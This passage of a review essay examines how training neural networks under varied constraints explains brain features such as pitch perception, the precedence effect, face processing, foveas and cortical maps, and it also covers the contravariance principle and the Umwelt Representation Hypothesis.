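3. If networks trained under constraint A develop a property that the brain has, and otherwise similar networks trained under B, C or D do not, then A produces the property in those networks.
4. A constraint that produces a property in networks is likely to have the same effect in a brain that faced it.

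The conclusion is that A is a candidate explanation of the property in the brain. It is only a candidate, because experiments on networks can establish the third premise but not the first or the fourth.

Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) give the main statement of this approach in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*. They point out that neuroscientists often ask how a brain performs a task but less often ask why it works that way. The label "evolution in silico" fits their proposal only loosely, since retraining usually involves no population, mutation or inheritance. Tehrani-Saleh (2021), in *The Evolution of Fundamental Neural Circuits for Cognition in Silico*, used similar words literally, to describe Darwinian selection among simulated brains.

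An older example shows why the third premise needs both halves. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a small network to reproduce images while keeping its total activity low. Its units came to respond to edges at particular angles, much as V1 neurons do, though nobody had built this in. V1 neurons may therefore prefer edges because this lets them encode natural images with little activity, but networks trained to name objects develop similar edge filters in their early layers. Since at least two objectives produce edge filters, the filters alone can't show which objective shaped V1. Cao and Yamins (2021) point out in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the object-naming networks predict V1's responses more accurately. This favours the second explanation, but finding it out required measuring more than the presence of edge filters.

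### What to vary and what counts as strong evidence

Researchers can vary the objective, the data, the architecture and the learning rule. They can change the data by removing a feature of the environment, such as echoes, or by supplying more examples. In *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) found that sound-recognition networks trained on larger collections matched both human behaviour and brain responses more closely. Architecture includes anything the designer fixes in advance. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) gave a network adjustable gains, which amplify some features of a sound over others. They then trained it to follow one talker, to see whether it would succeed and fail where people do.

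The learning rule gets less attention, and most studies use backpropagation with labelled examples. One exception is *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* (2025), in which a small, fixed "teacher" circuit trains a larger network to locate sounds. The teacher is modelled on a brainstem structure and can distinguish left from right, but can't give an exact direction. This is closer to the situation of a newborn animal, which isn't given the exact angle of each sound it hears.

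Kanwisher and colleagues describe what would make the evidence strong. Many networks of varied design should show the property, and many others should lack it, because any two networks may differ by accident. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* (2025) applies similar reasoning by treating several architectures like participants in an experiment and averaging their results. The networks with and without the property should also differ as little as possible, so that researchers can identify the smallest difference sufficient to produce the property. The effect should be about as large in the networks as in people. Finally, researchers should preregister their predictions, recording them before seeing the results, because networks are easier to produce and test than animals, and a team could keep training new ones until one happens to fit.

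### Pitch

A sung or bowed note contains a fundamental frequency, say 200 Hz, and harmonics at whole multiples of it, such as 400 and 600 Hz. People hear the note's pitch as 200 Hz even when the 200 Hz component is missing. They can detect very small differences in pitch between notes that include low-numbered harmonics, but do much worse when only high-numbered ones remain. The traditional explanation is that the filters of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound by frequency, separate the low harmonics from one another but blur the high ones together.

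*Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics* (Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott, 2021) tested this explanation with networks whose input came from a detailed simulation of the human cochlea and 100 auditory nerve fibres. The researchers prepared 2.1 million 50-millisecond clips of speech and musical instruments mixed with background noise. The networks had to assign each clip to one of 700 fundamental frequencies, spaced a sixteenth of a semitone apart. The researchers trained 400 architectures, kept the ten most accurate, and ran them through five classic listening experiments with synthetic tones, which had not been part of the training.

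The ten networks reproduced the main human result in all five experiments, though not always its size. For example, mistuning a single harmonic shifted their pitch judgements less than it shifts people's. Across all 400 architectures, the more accurate networks were also more human-like in four of the experiments. The fifth used "transposed" tones, which present the timing of a low-frequency tone at a high-frequency place in the cochlea. People judge the pitch of these tones poorly, and so did all the networks, however accurate they were.

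To test the traditional explanation, Saddler and colleagues retrained the ten architectures with cochlear filters half as wide or twice as wide as in humans, and with filters that separate all harmonics equally well. If the filters set the limit, changing them should have moved it, but it stayed at about the sixth harmonic in every case. The smallest difference the networks could detect also barely changed (0.27% with the narrow filters, 0.32% with human ones).

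Changing the sounds had a much larger effect. Speech and music have most of their energy at low frequencies. When the researchers trained networks on synthetic tones with most of their energy at high frequencies, the human pattern reversed. These networks did badly with low-numbered harmonics and well with high-numbered ones alone, and their results correlated with people's at −0.98. Training on synthetic tones with natural spectra restored the human pattern, so little else about speech or music seems necessary for it. A property can therefore look inevitable just because nobody has varied the constraint it depends on. The result with transposed tones had looked unavoidable across 400 architectures, but it reversed in networks trained on recordings with the low frequencies reduced by filtering.

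Background noise during training also affected how the networks judged pitch. Networks trained in noise could judge the pitch of tones with a missing fundamental to within 1%, as people can. This ability weakened when there was less noise in training, and networks trained in silence relied almost entirely on the lowest harmonics. This makes sense, because a listener has little need to learn to judge pitch without the fundamental if noise never masks it.

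The ear still mattered, but because of its timing. Auditory nerve fibres fire in step with the sound wave (phase locking), and the standard simulation of the human ear sets the upper limit for this at 3,000 Hz. Lowering the limit to 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz made the networks less accurate and less human-like. At the lower limits they also got worse as tones got louder, which people don't. Simulating ten times as many nerve fibres at the 50 Hz limit helped only modestly, and raising the limit to 6,000 or 9,000 Hz brought almost no benefit. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, later found that precise timing also makes networks more human-like at locating sounds and perceiving speech, though how much they need it depends on the task.

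The idea that everyday sounds explain pitch perception is older than these networks. The review *Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch* (2023) credits Saddler and colleagues with adding quantitative comparisons between model and human performance. But when the team replaced the simulated cochlea with filters that the network could learn, the results were less human-like in two of the five experiments, and the filters did not come to resemble those of the ear. Saddler and colleagues therefore treat the ear as a given, shaped by many tasks besides pitch. That is reasonable, but their networks then explain why pitch perception is as it is only for an animal that already has a human cochlea.

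### Echoes and the location of sounds

When two clicks come from different directions a few thousandths of a second apart, people hear one click, at the location of the first. Researchers had long suspected that this "precedence effect" is an adaptation to echoes, which arrive after the original sound and from misleading directions. They could not test this directly, because a person cannot be raised in a world without echoes.

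In *Deep neural network models of sound localization*, Francl and McDermott (2020) did this with networks that had to report the direction of a sound's source. The input was natural sounds passed through simulated human ears in virtual rooms with background noise. The team kept ten of about 1,500 candidate models, according to Analytics India Magazine's *This new AI model can tell where the sound came from*. On new sounds, the best networks were off by 4.4 degrees horizontally and 5.3 degrees vertically, not counting confusions between front and back. On recordings that the researchers made in a real conference room with microphones in a mannequin's ears, the networks were about as accurate as people are under good conditions.

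The networks showed a precedence effect. When one click came from 45 degrees to the left and another from 45 degrees to the right, the networks gave a location in the middle if the clicks were simultaneous, and the location of the first click if the second came after a short delay. At longer delays people hear two clicks, but the networks could output only one location, which was again between the two.

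Francl and McDermott then trained the same ten architectures in three altered worlds:

| What the training world lacked | Where the networks departed most from people |
|---|---|
| Echoes | The precedence effect disappeared, and the use of timing differences between the ears changed |
| Background noise | Localisation depended differently on how wide a range of frequencies a sound contained |
| Natural sounds (replaced by narrow bands of noise) | Switching to another person's ears had an abnormal effect, probably because the networks had not learned the ear's cues to height |

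Removing echoes abolished the precedence effect, while the other two changes left it largely intact. This is close to an ideal test of the third premise, because the architecture, task and ears stayed the same and each change to the environment had different effects. The networks trained in altered environments also all did worse in the real conference room. The human-like habits were therefore useful, and not just a by-product of a particular training set.

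The study can't show whether evolution built the effect into the auditory system or each child learns it from living in rooms. The researchers first selected an architecture and then trained its weights, which resembles evolution followed by individual learning, but they warn that the stages don't correspond cleanly. So despite its name, the "evolution in silico" argument can identify the problem that a brain has adapted to, but it can't show whether the species or the individual adapted.

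New predictions would be a further test, because the networks' designers already knew the classic effects. Francl and McDermott had their model locate musical instruments, and its median error ranged from about 1 degree for one reed instrument to 40 degrees for one mallet instrument. The pandemic halted their planned experiment with human listeners. Francl tried it on himself, blindfolded in a rotating chair, and also had trouble with the sounds that the model located poorly.

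### Faces

Turning a picture upside down makes faces much harder to recognise than it does most other objects. Psychologists long took this face-inversion effect as a sign that face recognition is special. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested whether the effect might simply result from learning to tell faces apart. They found it in networks trained to identify individual people, but not in networks trained to categorise objects.

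The object networks had been trained on fewer faces, which could have explained the difference. To rule this out, the team trained another network on objects plus a matching number of faces, all under the single label "face". This network learned to detect faces but still did not show the human pattern. Training on many faces is therefore not enough, and having to distinguish one face from another seems to matter. This control meets the demand for a small difference unusually well, because it changes little except whether the network must identify individual faces or only detect them.

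The effect also appeared in a network trained to distinguish cars, which did worse when the cars were upside down. A network trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones. The likely cause is training to make fine distinctions among things that nearly always appear the same way up. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, used a similar design to study why people see faces in clouds and sockets. They trained networks on different combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces and categorising objects, and concluded that this tendency comes from being optimised to recognise both faces and objects.

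The human brain also has areas that respond mainly to faces. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, asked why the brain would process faces separately. They trained one network on both faces and objects, then lesioned it by switching off the units that contributed most to one task. Lesioning the units most important for faces damaged face recognition far more than object recognition, and the reverse was true for objects. The design did not require this split, since the network could have used the same units for both tasks. Lesions are also better evidence of specialization than selective responses are, as Lindsay's idle "object detectors" showed. The split probably arose because the two tasks need different features, since networks trained only on objects did poorly on faces and vice versa.

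Networks also separated other categories from objects to varying degrees, including food. This looked like a mismatch with the brain, because earlier imaging had given little evidence of a food area. In 2022, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher reported a part of human visual cortex that responds selectively to food, so the networks now matched the brain on this point, though they had not changed. The result of such a comparison therefore depends on how accurately the brain has been described so far. And if networks tend to set aside separate units for any category they have to learn in detail, anyone making the argument still has to explain why the brain has dedicated areas for only some categories.

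### From the constraint to its effect

Once researchers have found the responsible constraint, they can ask why it has that effect, a question Kanwisher and colleagues call the "why of the why." The answer is easy for the precedence effect, since a system that relies on late sounds will often be wrong in a room with echoes. It is harder for faces. Part of the answer is that faces and objects need different features, but researchers still have to find out what those features are and why one set can't serve both purposes.

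Answering this may involve examining the network's internal workings, but Kanwisher and colleagues do not claim that a network and a brain share a mechanism. Their argument requires only that both have adapted to the same problem and that the problem limits what a good solution can look like. Even if a network reproduced the precedence effect through quite different steps from those in the auditory system, echoes would still be a good explanation of why both have it.

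Cao and Yamins go further, arguing that success at a difficult task is evidence of similar causal organisation. Under their contravariance principle, which also supports the fourth premise, the harder a task is, the fewer workable solutions it has and the more alike any two of them are likely to be. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories. A network that can do this is therefore more likely to resemble the primate visual system, which can do something similar.

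By their definition, task *A* is harder than task *B* if every system that solves *A* also solves *B*. If *S*(*A*) is the set of systems that solve *A*, then

$$S(A) \subseteq S(B) \quad\Rightarrow\quad |S(A)| \le |S(B)|$$

Cao and Yamins acknowledge that this is a tautology, but it concerns only the number of solutions, and fewer solutions need not be more alike. For example, 1 and 100 are only two of the numbers from 1 to 100, yet they are farther apart than any other two. Whether the few solutions to a hard task are similar is an empirical question. Many tasks also can't be ranked by difficulty under this definition. Networks that recognise objects do poorly on faces, and vice versa, so neither task is harder than the other in this sense.

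If one task includes another, any property required to solve the easier task will also appear in networks trained on the harder one. Researchers who train only on the harder task may then attribute that property to it, even though the easier task would have been enough to produce it. The face-detection control guards against this mistake, which is a good reason to insist on the smallest sufficient difference.

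The principle also counts against neuroscientists' common practice of simplifying a task until they can analyse it completely. Cao and Yamins argue that this can cause confusion because a simple task may have many unrelated solutions, and they recommend using difficult, natural tasks from the start. An alternative is to keep the task simple and shrink the network until it is barely large enough to perform it.

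*Contravariance Theory*, by Yamins and Aran Nayebi, replaces the informal idea with theorems. It measures difficulty by *m*, the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinear step the task actually requires. Suppose that two networks solve the task and that their activities match exactly, up to a linear map, in two successive layers. If the first of these layers has *d* units, then

$$\text{share of units with a direct counterpart} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}$$

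So if a task needs 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80% of the layer's units must have a partner in the other network that does the same thing up to a change of scale. A second theorem assumes only that the networks' final layers match linearly. If the networks are also minimal, roughly meaning that no unit is redundant, their earlier layers match linearly too, except for a set of weight settings so small that a random draw has zero probability of landing in it.

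Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarity between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They speculate that evolution favours minimality because it saves energy, but nobody has shown that brains are minimal. Training also doesn't draw weights at random, and it could favour the exceptional settings. A brain does much more than name objects, so it may not even match the network at the final layer, which is the argument's starting condition.

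Cao and Yamins accept that some features of brains may be due to genetic drift or to the path evolution happened to take. If several solutions were possible and only one arose, there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on the same task to resemble it, and there may be no reason why brains use that one rather than another. Some properties may also come from physical limits, such as the space and energy available for wiring, that ordinary training leaves out.

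The contravariance principle reduces the conflict with universality because it allows different tasks to produce different results. It predicts that networks with different architectures become alike when they solve the same hard task, which would make it difficult to learn from them which architecture shaped the brain. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts agreement even across tasks, but only for systems that learn about the same world. A world without echoes is a different world, so the results on pitch and localisation don't contradict the hypothesis. The face experiments are harder to reconcile with it, because networks trained on the same kinds of pictures behaved differently depending on their task. A defender could reply that these networks were small and narrowly trained, and that the differences would shrink in a model trained on all the tasks at once.

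## Experiments that vary wiring, bodies and selection

In ordinary training, a network's connections take up no room, its images come from a camera that never changes, and it starts from random weights instead of inheriting anything. Some researchers have changed these conditions to see which properties of eyes and brains the changes can explain.

### The optic nerve and the fovea

A typical retinal output cell responds to a bright spot with a dark surround, or to the reverse, whereas V1 neurons respond most strongly to edges. Older theories explained both patterns as efficient ways to encode images, but they had to assume that the retina limits its connections while V1 limits its firing. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) looked for a single cause in the optic nerve, which carries all visual signals from the eye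 but has far fewer fibres than the visual cortex has neurons.

In one study, researchers trained a whole network, made up of a two-layer "retina" followed by a "cortex" of varying depth, to name objects in small greyscale photographs. They varied the number of channels at the retina's output, where a channel is one filter applied at every position in the image. With 32 channels, as many as in the other convolutional layers, the retina's output units mostly preferred edges. With four, two or one, they had centre-surround responses, and edge units appeared in the first layer of the cortex. This pattern held at every cortical depth tested except zero, where the cortex had no convolutional layers and the retina's filters were hard to interpret.

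In mammals, signals from the retina reach V1 through a relay in the thalamus that has about as many neurons as the retina has outputs and also has centre-surround cells. When the researchers added a second narrow layer to represent this relay, both narrow layers developed centre-surround units, and edge units appeared only where the network widened again. In another version, each output unit could learn its own filter, so the number of cells was limited but the number of cell types was not. Centre-surround units still appeared, so the limited number of fibres seems to produce them.

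The depth of the cortex also affected how the retina processed images. The retina passed on a fairly faithful image when the cortex was deep, but discarded more of the image and picked out features useful for naming objects when the cortex was shallow. Animals show a similar pattern. Frogs have retinal cells that detect flies, while the most common retinal cells in primates respond mainly to spots of light. But frogs and primates differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether a more complex brain leads to a simpler retina.

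Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, removed those differences by training networks of two to five layers on the same pictures and task. In the shallowest networks, the first layer had more selective units, and a linear classifier could identify objects from it more accurately than in the deeper networks. A nearest-neighbour classifier did better on the first layer of the deeper networks, so the information was there in a form that needed further processing. Mahner and colleagues had found no significant effect of architecture on how universal a model's dimensions are, but they examined the layer just before the output, and architecture may have a clearer effect on early layers.

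Primate vision is also uneven. It is sharp in the fovea, a small central region of the retina, and blurred around it. Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen (2016), in *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes*, note that the human retina has 1.5 million output cells, which provide about 300,000 separate samples of the image. These would cover a patch only 5 degrees across if they were packed at the highest useful density. If they were spread evenly over the whole visual field, a person could not read even the largest letters on an eye chart.

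They built a retina of 144 sampling points to test whether training would arrive at the same compromise. Each point averaged the image over a small patch. The network had four glimpses to identify a handwritten digit hidden among fragments of other digits. Training could move the points within the retina and change the widths of their patches. After training, the layout stayed fixed and the network could only shift its gaze. The points began as an even grid and ended as a dense centre of narrow patches surrounded by sparse, wide ones. The effect was stronger when the digits varied in size.

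Another version of the network could also zoom. If point *i* has position *μ<sub>i</sub>* and width *σ<sub>i</sub>* in the retina, then its position and width in the picture are

$$\hat{\mu}_i = (s_c - \mu_i)\,s_z \qquad\qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sigma_i\,s_z$$

where *s<sub>c</sub>* controls the direction of gaze and *s<sub>z</sub>* the zoom. When *s<sub>z</sub>* is fixed at 1, the retina can take in the whole scene and also see fine detail only if its patches have different widths. A network that controls *s<sub>z</sub>* can widen every patch to search and narrow every patch to read, and its grid stayed much more even. It misidentified 4.0% of the digits, compared with 5.1% for the network with a fovea and 11.8% for one stuck with the original grid. The fovea thus seems to do the job of a zoom lens for an eye that hasn't got one.

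The fovea in turn affects where people look. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a simulated fovea to understand scenes. Like human viewers, it looked first towards the centre and then at people, text and objects that someone was looking at or holding. Both its objective and its body contributed to the match, since agents trained to search or classify scenes predicted human gaze less accurately, as did agents whose peripheral vision was better or worse than a human's.

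### Wiring and the layout of the cortex

Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and in much of the cortex neurons with similar preferences lie close together. In 2024, Eshed Margalit and colleagues gave each unit of an image network a position on a simulated cortical sheet. They trained the network both to learn generally useful visual features and to make neighbouring units respond similarly. An early layer developed maps of preferred edge angles like those in V1, and a late layer developed patches selective for categories such as faces. The training directly rewarded similarity between neighbours, so the informative result is the maps' particular layouts rather than their smoothness.

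In 2023, Jascha Achterberg and colleagues penalised long connections in networks whose units had positions in three-dimensional space and could send signals back to one another. As the networks learned a simple decision task, they formed tightly connected clusters with few links between them, as brains do. Networks with a penalty that ignored distance showed less of this clustering.

However, some brain regions lack such orderly maps. In *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026) asked whether this depends on what a region has to represent. They took networks trained for sight, touch, hearing, smell and memory for relationships, such as which object is where. A separate algorithm then arranged each network's activity on a flat sheet, placing similar responses close together. The maps for sight, touch and hearing were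 orderly, scoring 0.90, 0.86 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smell map scored 0.11, and the memory map was also disordered.

The networks for sight, touch and hearing had started with local connections, which alone might have produced the order. To check this, the team trained fully connected networks from scratch. Local connections developed for sight, touch and hearing, but not for smell. Forcing local connections on the smell and memory networks made them perform worse and left their maps disordered. The order therefore seems to come from the input, since neighbouring points in a picture tend to be similar, while neighbouring smell receptors need not respond alike. But the researchers used simulated odours without any spatial order, so the smell result depends on how closely the simulation matches real odours.

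Imam and colleagues connect these maps to a pattern in the brains of 182 mammal species. After correction for the size of a core set of brain structures, species with a large olfactory system tend to have a small neocortex (a correlation of −0.63) and a large hippocampus (0.46). The nine-banded armadillo, which forages by smell, has a hippocampus twice the expected size and a neocortex 2.8 times smaller than expected. The link with the hippocampus is puzzling because the hippocampus serves memory and navigation, and smell is only one of its inputs. They propose that smell and memory both need widespread connections, and that evolution enlarges or shrinks all the tissue with such connections together.

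The team illustrated this by evolving a network with a movable boundary. On one side were locally connected parts for sight, touch and hearing, and on the other were parts with distributed connections for smell and memory. Selection over 50 generations favoured sight, smell or a mixture of the two. When it favoured smell, the memory part grew as well, although its performance did not count towards fitness. But this outcome was built in. If the network has *N* units and a share *b* of them lies on the distributed side, then

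$$n_{\text{smell}} = n_{\text{memory}} = \frac{bN}{2} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{sight}} = n_{\text{touch}} = n_{\text{hearing}} = \frac{(1-b)N}{3}$$

because each side divides its units equally among its parts. Only *b* could evolve, so smell and memory had to grow together and at the expense of the other three. The simulation confirms that a single developmental setting would be enough to produce the mammalian pattern, which is how Imam and colleagues present it. It is not evidence that mammals have such a setting. The experiments on maps are more informative because they could have come out differently.

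### Evolving eyes and behaviour together

In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) let many more traits evolve. Their agents are spheres that move through a simulated physical world, and the genome can encode about 10<sup>20</sup> different visual systems. One group of genes sets the number of eyes, their placement and their field of view. Another controls the pupil and a transparent element that bends light. A third sets the size of the agent's network and how many past images it can store. Mutations can also add or remove photoreceptors.

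The simulation runs two nested loops. In the inner loop, each agent starts with an untrained network and learns its task by trial and error, for up to a million steps. Its fitness is its score after training. The outer loop uses the fitness of 16 agents to choose the genomes of the next generation, for 50 to 100 generations in most experiments. Offspring inherit the design of the eyes and the network but none of what their parents learned, so selection favors eyes that agents can learn to use well.

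The researchers compared two tasks. In the navigation task, agents had to move through a maze as fast as possible without hitting the striped walls. In the detection task, they had to reach one of three similar spheres and avoid the other two, which differed only in the orientation of a fine pattern. The researchers designed this task to resemble telling food from poison. Every population descended from an agent with one eye, one photoreceptor and a 45-degree field of view.

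| | Navigation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes after 50 generations | Seven, spread around the body | Two, facing forward |
| Photoreceptors per eye | 4, in a row | 225, in a 15-by-15 grid |
| Closest natural counterpart | The "eyelets" of strepsipteran insects | Camera-type eyes |

Some navigating agents first evolved many single-receptor eyes, similar to an insect's compound eye. From about generation 15, many of them evolved fewer eyes with several receptors each instead. The simulation therefore did not explain why compound eyes are so common. Tiwary and colleagues suspect that it left out whatever makes compound eyes successful, such as how their units pack together or how the brain pools their signals.

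This comparison is less clean than the one between worlds with and without echoes, because the two tasks also had different mutation rules. Navigating agents could add photoreceptors only in a horizontal row, since their task was essentially flat, so they could never have evolved a 15-by-15 eye. The spread of the eyes is better evidence, because placement could evolve in both tasks. Some details also changed between versions of the study. In the January 2025 preprint, where agents started with a wider field of view, Tiwary and colleagues described the navigators' eyes as compound-type and reported that they covered 270 degrees, compared with 135 in the published version. The contrast between all-round and frontal vision appeared in both versions, but the exact designs seem to depend on the set-up.

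A further experiment concerned the origin of lenses. The team fixed the layout of the eyes that had evolved for detection and at first let only the pupil change. Leaving aside the sensor's own response, the image on the retina is

$$I = r^2\,(H * X) + N$$

where *X* is the scene, *H* is the blur that the optics apply to each point of it, *N* is noise and *r* is the radius of the pupil. A smaller pupil makes the image sharper, but halving the radius also cuts the light to a quarter while the noise stays the same. The pupils shrank over the generations until the eyes were close to pinholes, and then performance levelled off.

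At generation 30, the researchers allowed the transparent element to change its shape and refractive index. Performance dropped at first, because random shapes scatter light. By generation 50 the elements were slightly convex, and later they became proper lenses with wide pupils behind them. By generation 130, agents could reliably find the right sphere, while agents without optics found it only occasionally. The advantage of telling similar objects apart was enough to favour lenses, even though the fitness score did not include sharpness or brightness and nothing forced the lenses to be symmetrical.

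However, the designers had supplied the transparent material and a 4-by-4 grid of adjustable heights that could form a lens. The experiment therefore supports an explanation of why a lens is worth having once tissue can form one, but not of how tissue came to do so. The encoding also set other limits and possibilities in advance: a single mutation can add an entire eye, all eyes sit around the sphere's equator, and the left and right sides always mirror each other. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that their genes describe finished traits, while real genes affect traits indirectly and in combination. The results show which of the available eyes suits a task, but they are much weaker evidence of how easily evolution could reach it.

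The last experiment varied acuity and network size. Performance rose as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents of 0.69 for navigation, 0.74 for detection and 0.59 for a version of detection with moving objects, but only when acuity increased too. With poor eyes, performance eventually stopped improving however large the network became, and for a network of a given size, sharper eyes eventually brought little benefit. In the preprint, Tiwary and colleagues report that navigation went well with about 8,000 parameters and eyes that resolved 0.05 cycles per degree, while detection needed more than 40,000 parameters and 0.3 cycles per degree. These results fit the observation that animals with sharp vision devote more of their brains to it. However, the researchers set acuity and network size themselves, and neither used any of the agents' energy. In animals, sharper eyes and larger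 brains both use energy, so selection would favor them only when the benefit outweighed the energy used.

This work uses selection mainly as a search method. Cheung and colleagues used ordinary training in the same way, to improve the layout of a retina. The advantage of selection is that it can change features such as the number of eyes, which are hard to change through the small adjustments of training. Five runs of each experiment gave similar results, which suggests that the task mattered more than chance events in any one run.

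### Selection for the ability to learn

Evolution may also affect how a brain learns. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the starting weights of networks. In each generation, the networks trained briefly on a task, and those that performed best afterwards became parents. Selection therefore favoured networks that could learn the task. Offspring inherited their parents' starting weights, with small random changes, but nothing their parents had learned.

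One task was to learn the attributes of plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Even after 4,000 generations, the networks did badly on it within the short training each generation received. But when the researchers trained them for longer, they mastered it after 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. The evolved networks also made distinctions at every level from the start, whereas ordinary networks first learn broad ones, such as plants from animals, and only later tell birds from fish. If inherited structure can change the course of learning this much, the order in which an ordinary network learns is weak evidence about the order in which a child or young animal learns.

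It isn't yet clear whether selection produced the effect. One eLife reviewer asked for a control in which networks train briefly, receive random changes and train again, without selection. The reviewer also doubted that evolution could pass on a whole set of weights, since a genome doesn't specify every connection, and noted that real evolution prepares animals for many tasks, not one. The other reviewer suspected that the evolved weights just push all the items apart, which would make the task easier without reflecting its structure. This reviewer also thought the method was similar to existing ones, including Hinton and Nowlan's work on how learning can guide evolution. eLife's editors called the study useful but its evidence incomplete.

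### From explanation to design

If a constraint explains a good feature of brains, engineers might hope to get the same feature by copying the constraint. On their project page, *Artificial Cambrian Intelligence*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) present simulated evolution as a way to create new forms of AI as well as to study natural intelligence. According to Lund University, where one of the team works, engineers could use the same principles to make technology more robust, efficient and adaptable.

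The experiments on the eye give some reason for caution about copying biological features into machines. Lindsey and colleagues found that their networks became more accurate as the model optic nerve got wider, so the bottleneck that made the networks more like animals also made them less accurate. The network that could zoom made slightly fewer errors than the one with a fovea. Centre-surround cells and foveas are good solutions for an eye with few fibres and no zoom, but a machine without those limits may not need them. Copying a feature makes more sense if the machine faces the same limit, such as a small energy budget, or if the feature has some other benefit.

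Robustness could be such a benefit. In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first stage of several image networks with a fixed model of V1, made of edge filters, the nonlinear responses of V1 cells and random noise like that of real neurons. These "VOneNets" recognised ordinary photographs almost as well as the original networks and were better at recognising altered ones, especially those changed by adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to make a network misidentify a picture. But noise can make such attacks harder even if it doesn't resemble the brain's, and engineers can also improve resistance by training networks on attacked pictures, without a model of V1. Most leading image models still learn their first stage from data. Later work, such as *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), returned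 to the aim of explaining V1 itself.

In their roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Patrick Mineault and colleagues (2024) suggest that AI could become safer by imitating the brain's senses, architecture or recorded activity. They reason that people's abilities to cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without doing too much damage and cooperate with one another depend on how their brains are built and how they learn. They caution that several of their proposals need far more brain data than anyone has collected, and that a faithful copy of a human mind would not necessarily be safe, since people can also be deceitful and violent. Engineers would have to copy the useful properties without the harmful ones, and nobody yet knows which features of the brain produce most of these properties.

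## The view that systems align only where their constraints overlap

In the simulation by Tiwary and colleagues, agents that had to get through a maze evolved different eyes from agents that had to find food, and neither design was an inferior version of the other. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that systems represent things alike where they share constraints and differently where they don't, rather than all converging on a single best representation of the world.

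"Umwelt" is the German word for environment, but the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) gave it a narrower meaning. Feiten (2022) explains in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* that Uexküll believed every living creature inhabits its own world, which depends on its species, body, behaviour and surroundings. A bee, for example, can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red. Uexküll also thought that only the creature itself could experience this world. Bosch and colleagues use the word for the part of reality that a system can sense, understand and act on. A network can have an Umwelt in this sense, determined by its architecture, training data and objective.

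On this view, every system is a compromise. Sharp vision helps some hunters, but an animal that has to dodge a predator may do better with a quick, blurry impression. Sharp vision also requires more brain tissue, and a brain that processed the whole visual field as finely as the fovea's portion would have to be about ten times larger. Similarly, a network that distinguishes dog breeds learns different features from one that finds tumours, and neither is the better model of the world.

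### Whether differences are mistakes

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak applied the "Anna Karenina scenario" to whole networks. Bosch and colleagues point out that it can also be applied to individual dimensions. On this reading, the dimensions that capable systems share reflect the structure of the world, and the rest are errors that differ from system to system. Bosch and colleagues reply that many of the differences are systematic and useful.

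The best evidence for this view comes from comparing species. Bogong moths have visual neurons that work as a star compass, and migratory birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. It would be odd to call these abilities incomplete versions of human perception. Brain connectivity patterns also reflect how closely species are related, which random error would not produce.

People also differ from one another. Learning to read can produce a brain region that responds to written words, and heavy childhood exposure to Pokémon can produce one that responds to Pokémon. Some differences between networks and people are shared by many networks. For example, most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape.

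However, a systematic difference need not be useful. Bosch and colleagues' list includes colour blindness, which is unlikely to be an adaptation to a different way of life. It also includes differences between networks with different random starting weights, but these networks can have the same data, task and architecture, in which case their differences can't be adaptations to different conditions. The reliance on texture could be a shortcut that happens to work on the training photographs.

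Few universalists claim that every difference is an error, either. Chen and Bonner say that meaningful differences between networks may remain, and they don't advise researchers to stop looking for designs that best match the brain. Huh and colleagues limit the Platonic hypothesis to systems that do well at many tasks. They accept that a network for predicting protein structure may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and that systems may succeed at a narrow task by using shortcuts that don't reflect reality. The evidence from animals therefore counts against the claim that all successful systems converge, but much less against the claim that versatile systems with similar information do.

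### A sample of human worlds

Bosch and colleagues argue that representations depend on constraints, and that so many networks agree because they are less different than they look. People took the training photographs, usually of places where people live, and chose the categories. Even when training uses no labels, researchers tune it to produce representations that suit human purposes, and common architectures borrow ideas from human vision. The networks may therefore belong to one cluster of systems that share a human Umwelt.

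Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four researchers behind the Platonic hypothesis, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). The Wikipedia pictures and captions in the researchers' main experiment contained similar information by design. Efros said most things are harder to translate, which is why people visit art museums instead of only reading the catalogue.

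Universalists concede part of this. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often set out to build human-like systems, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips. Chen and Bonner stress that a universality score depends on which networks are compared. If every network in the set had learned to count red pixels, the red-pixel count would score as highly universal but have little to do with the brain.

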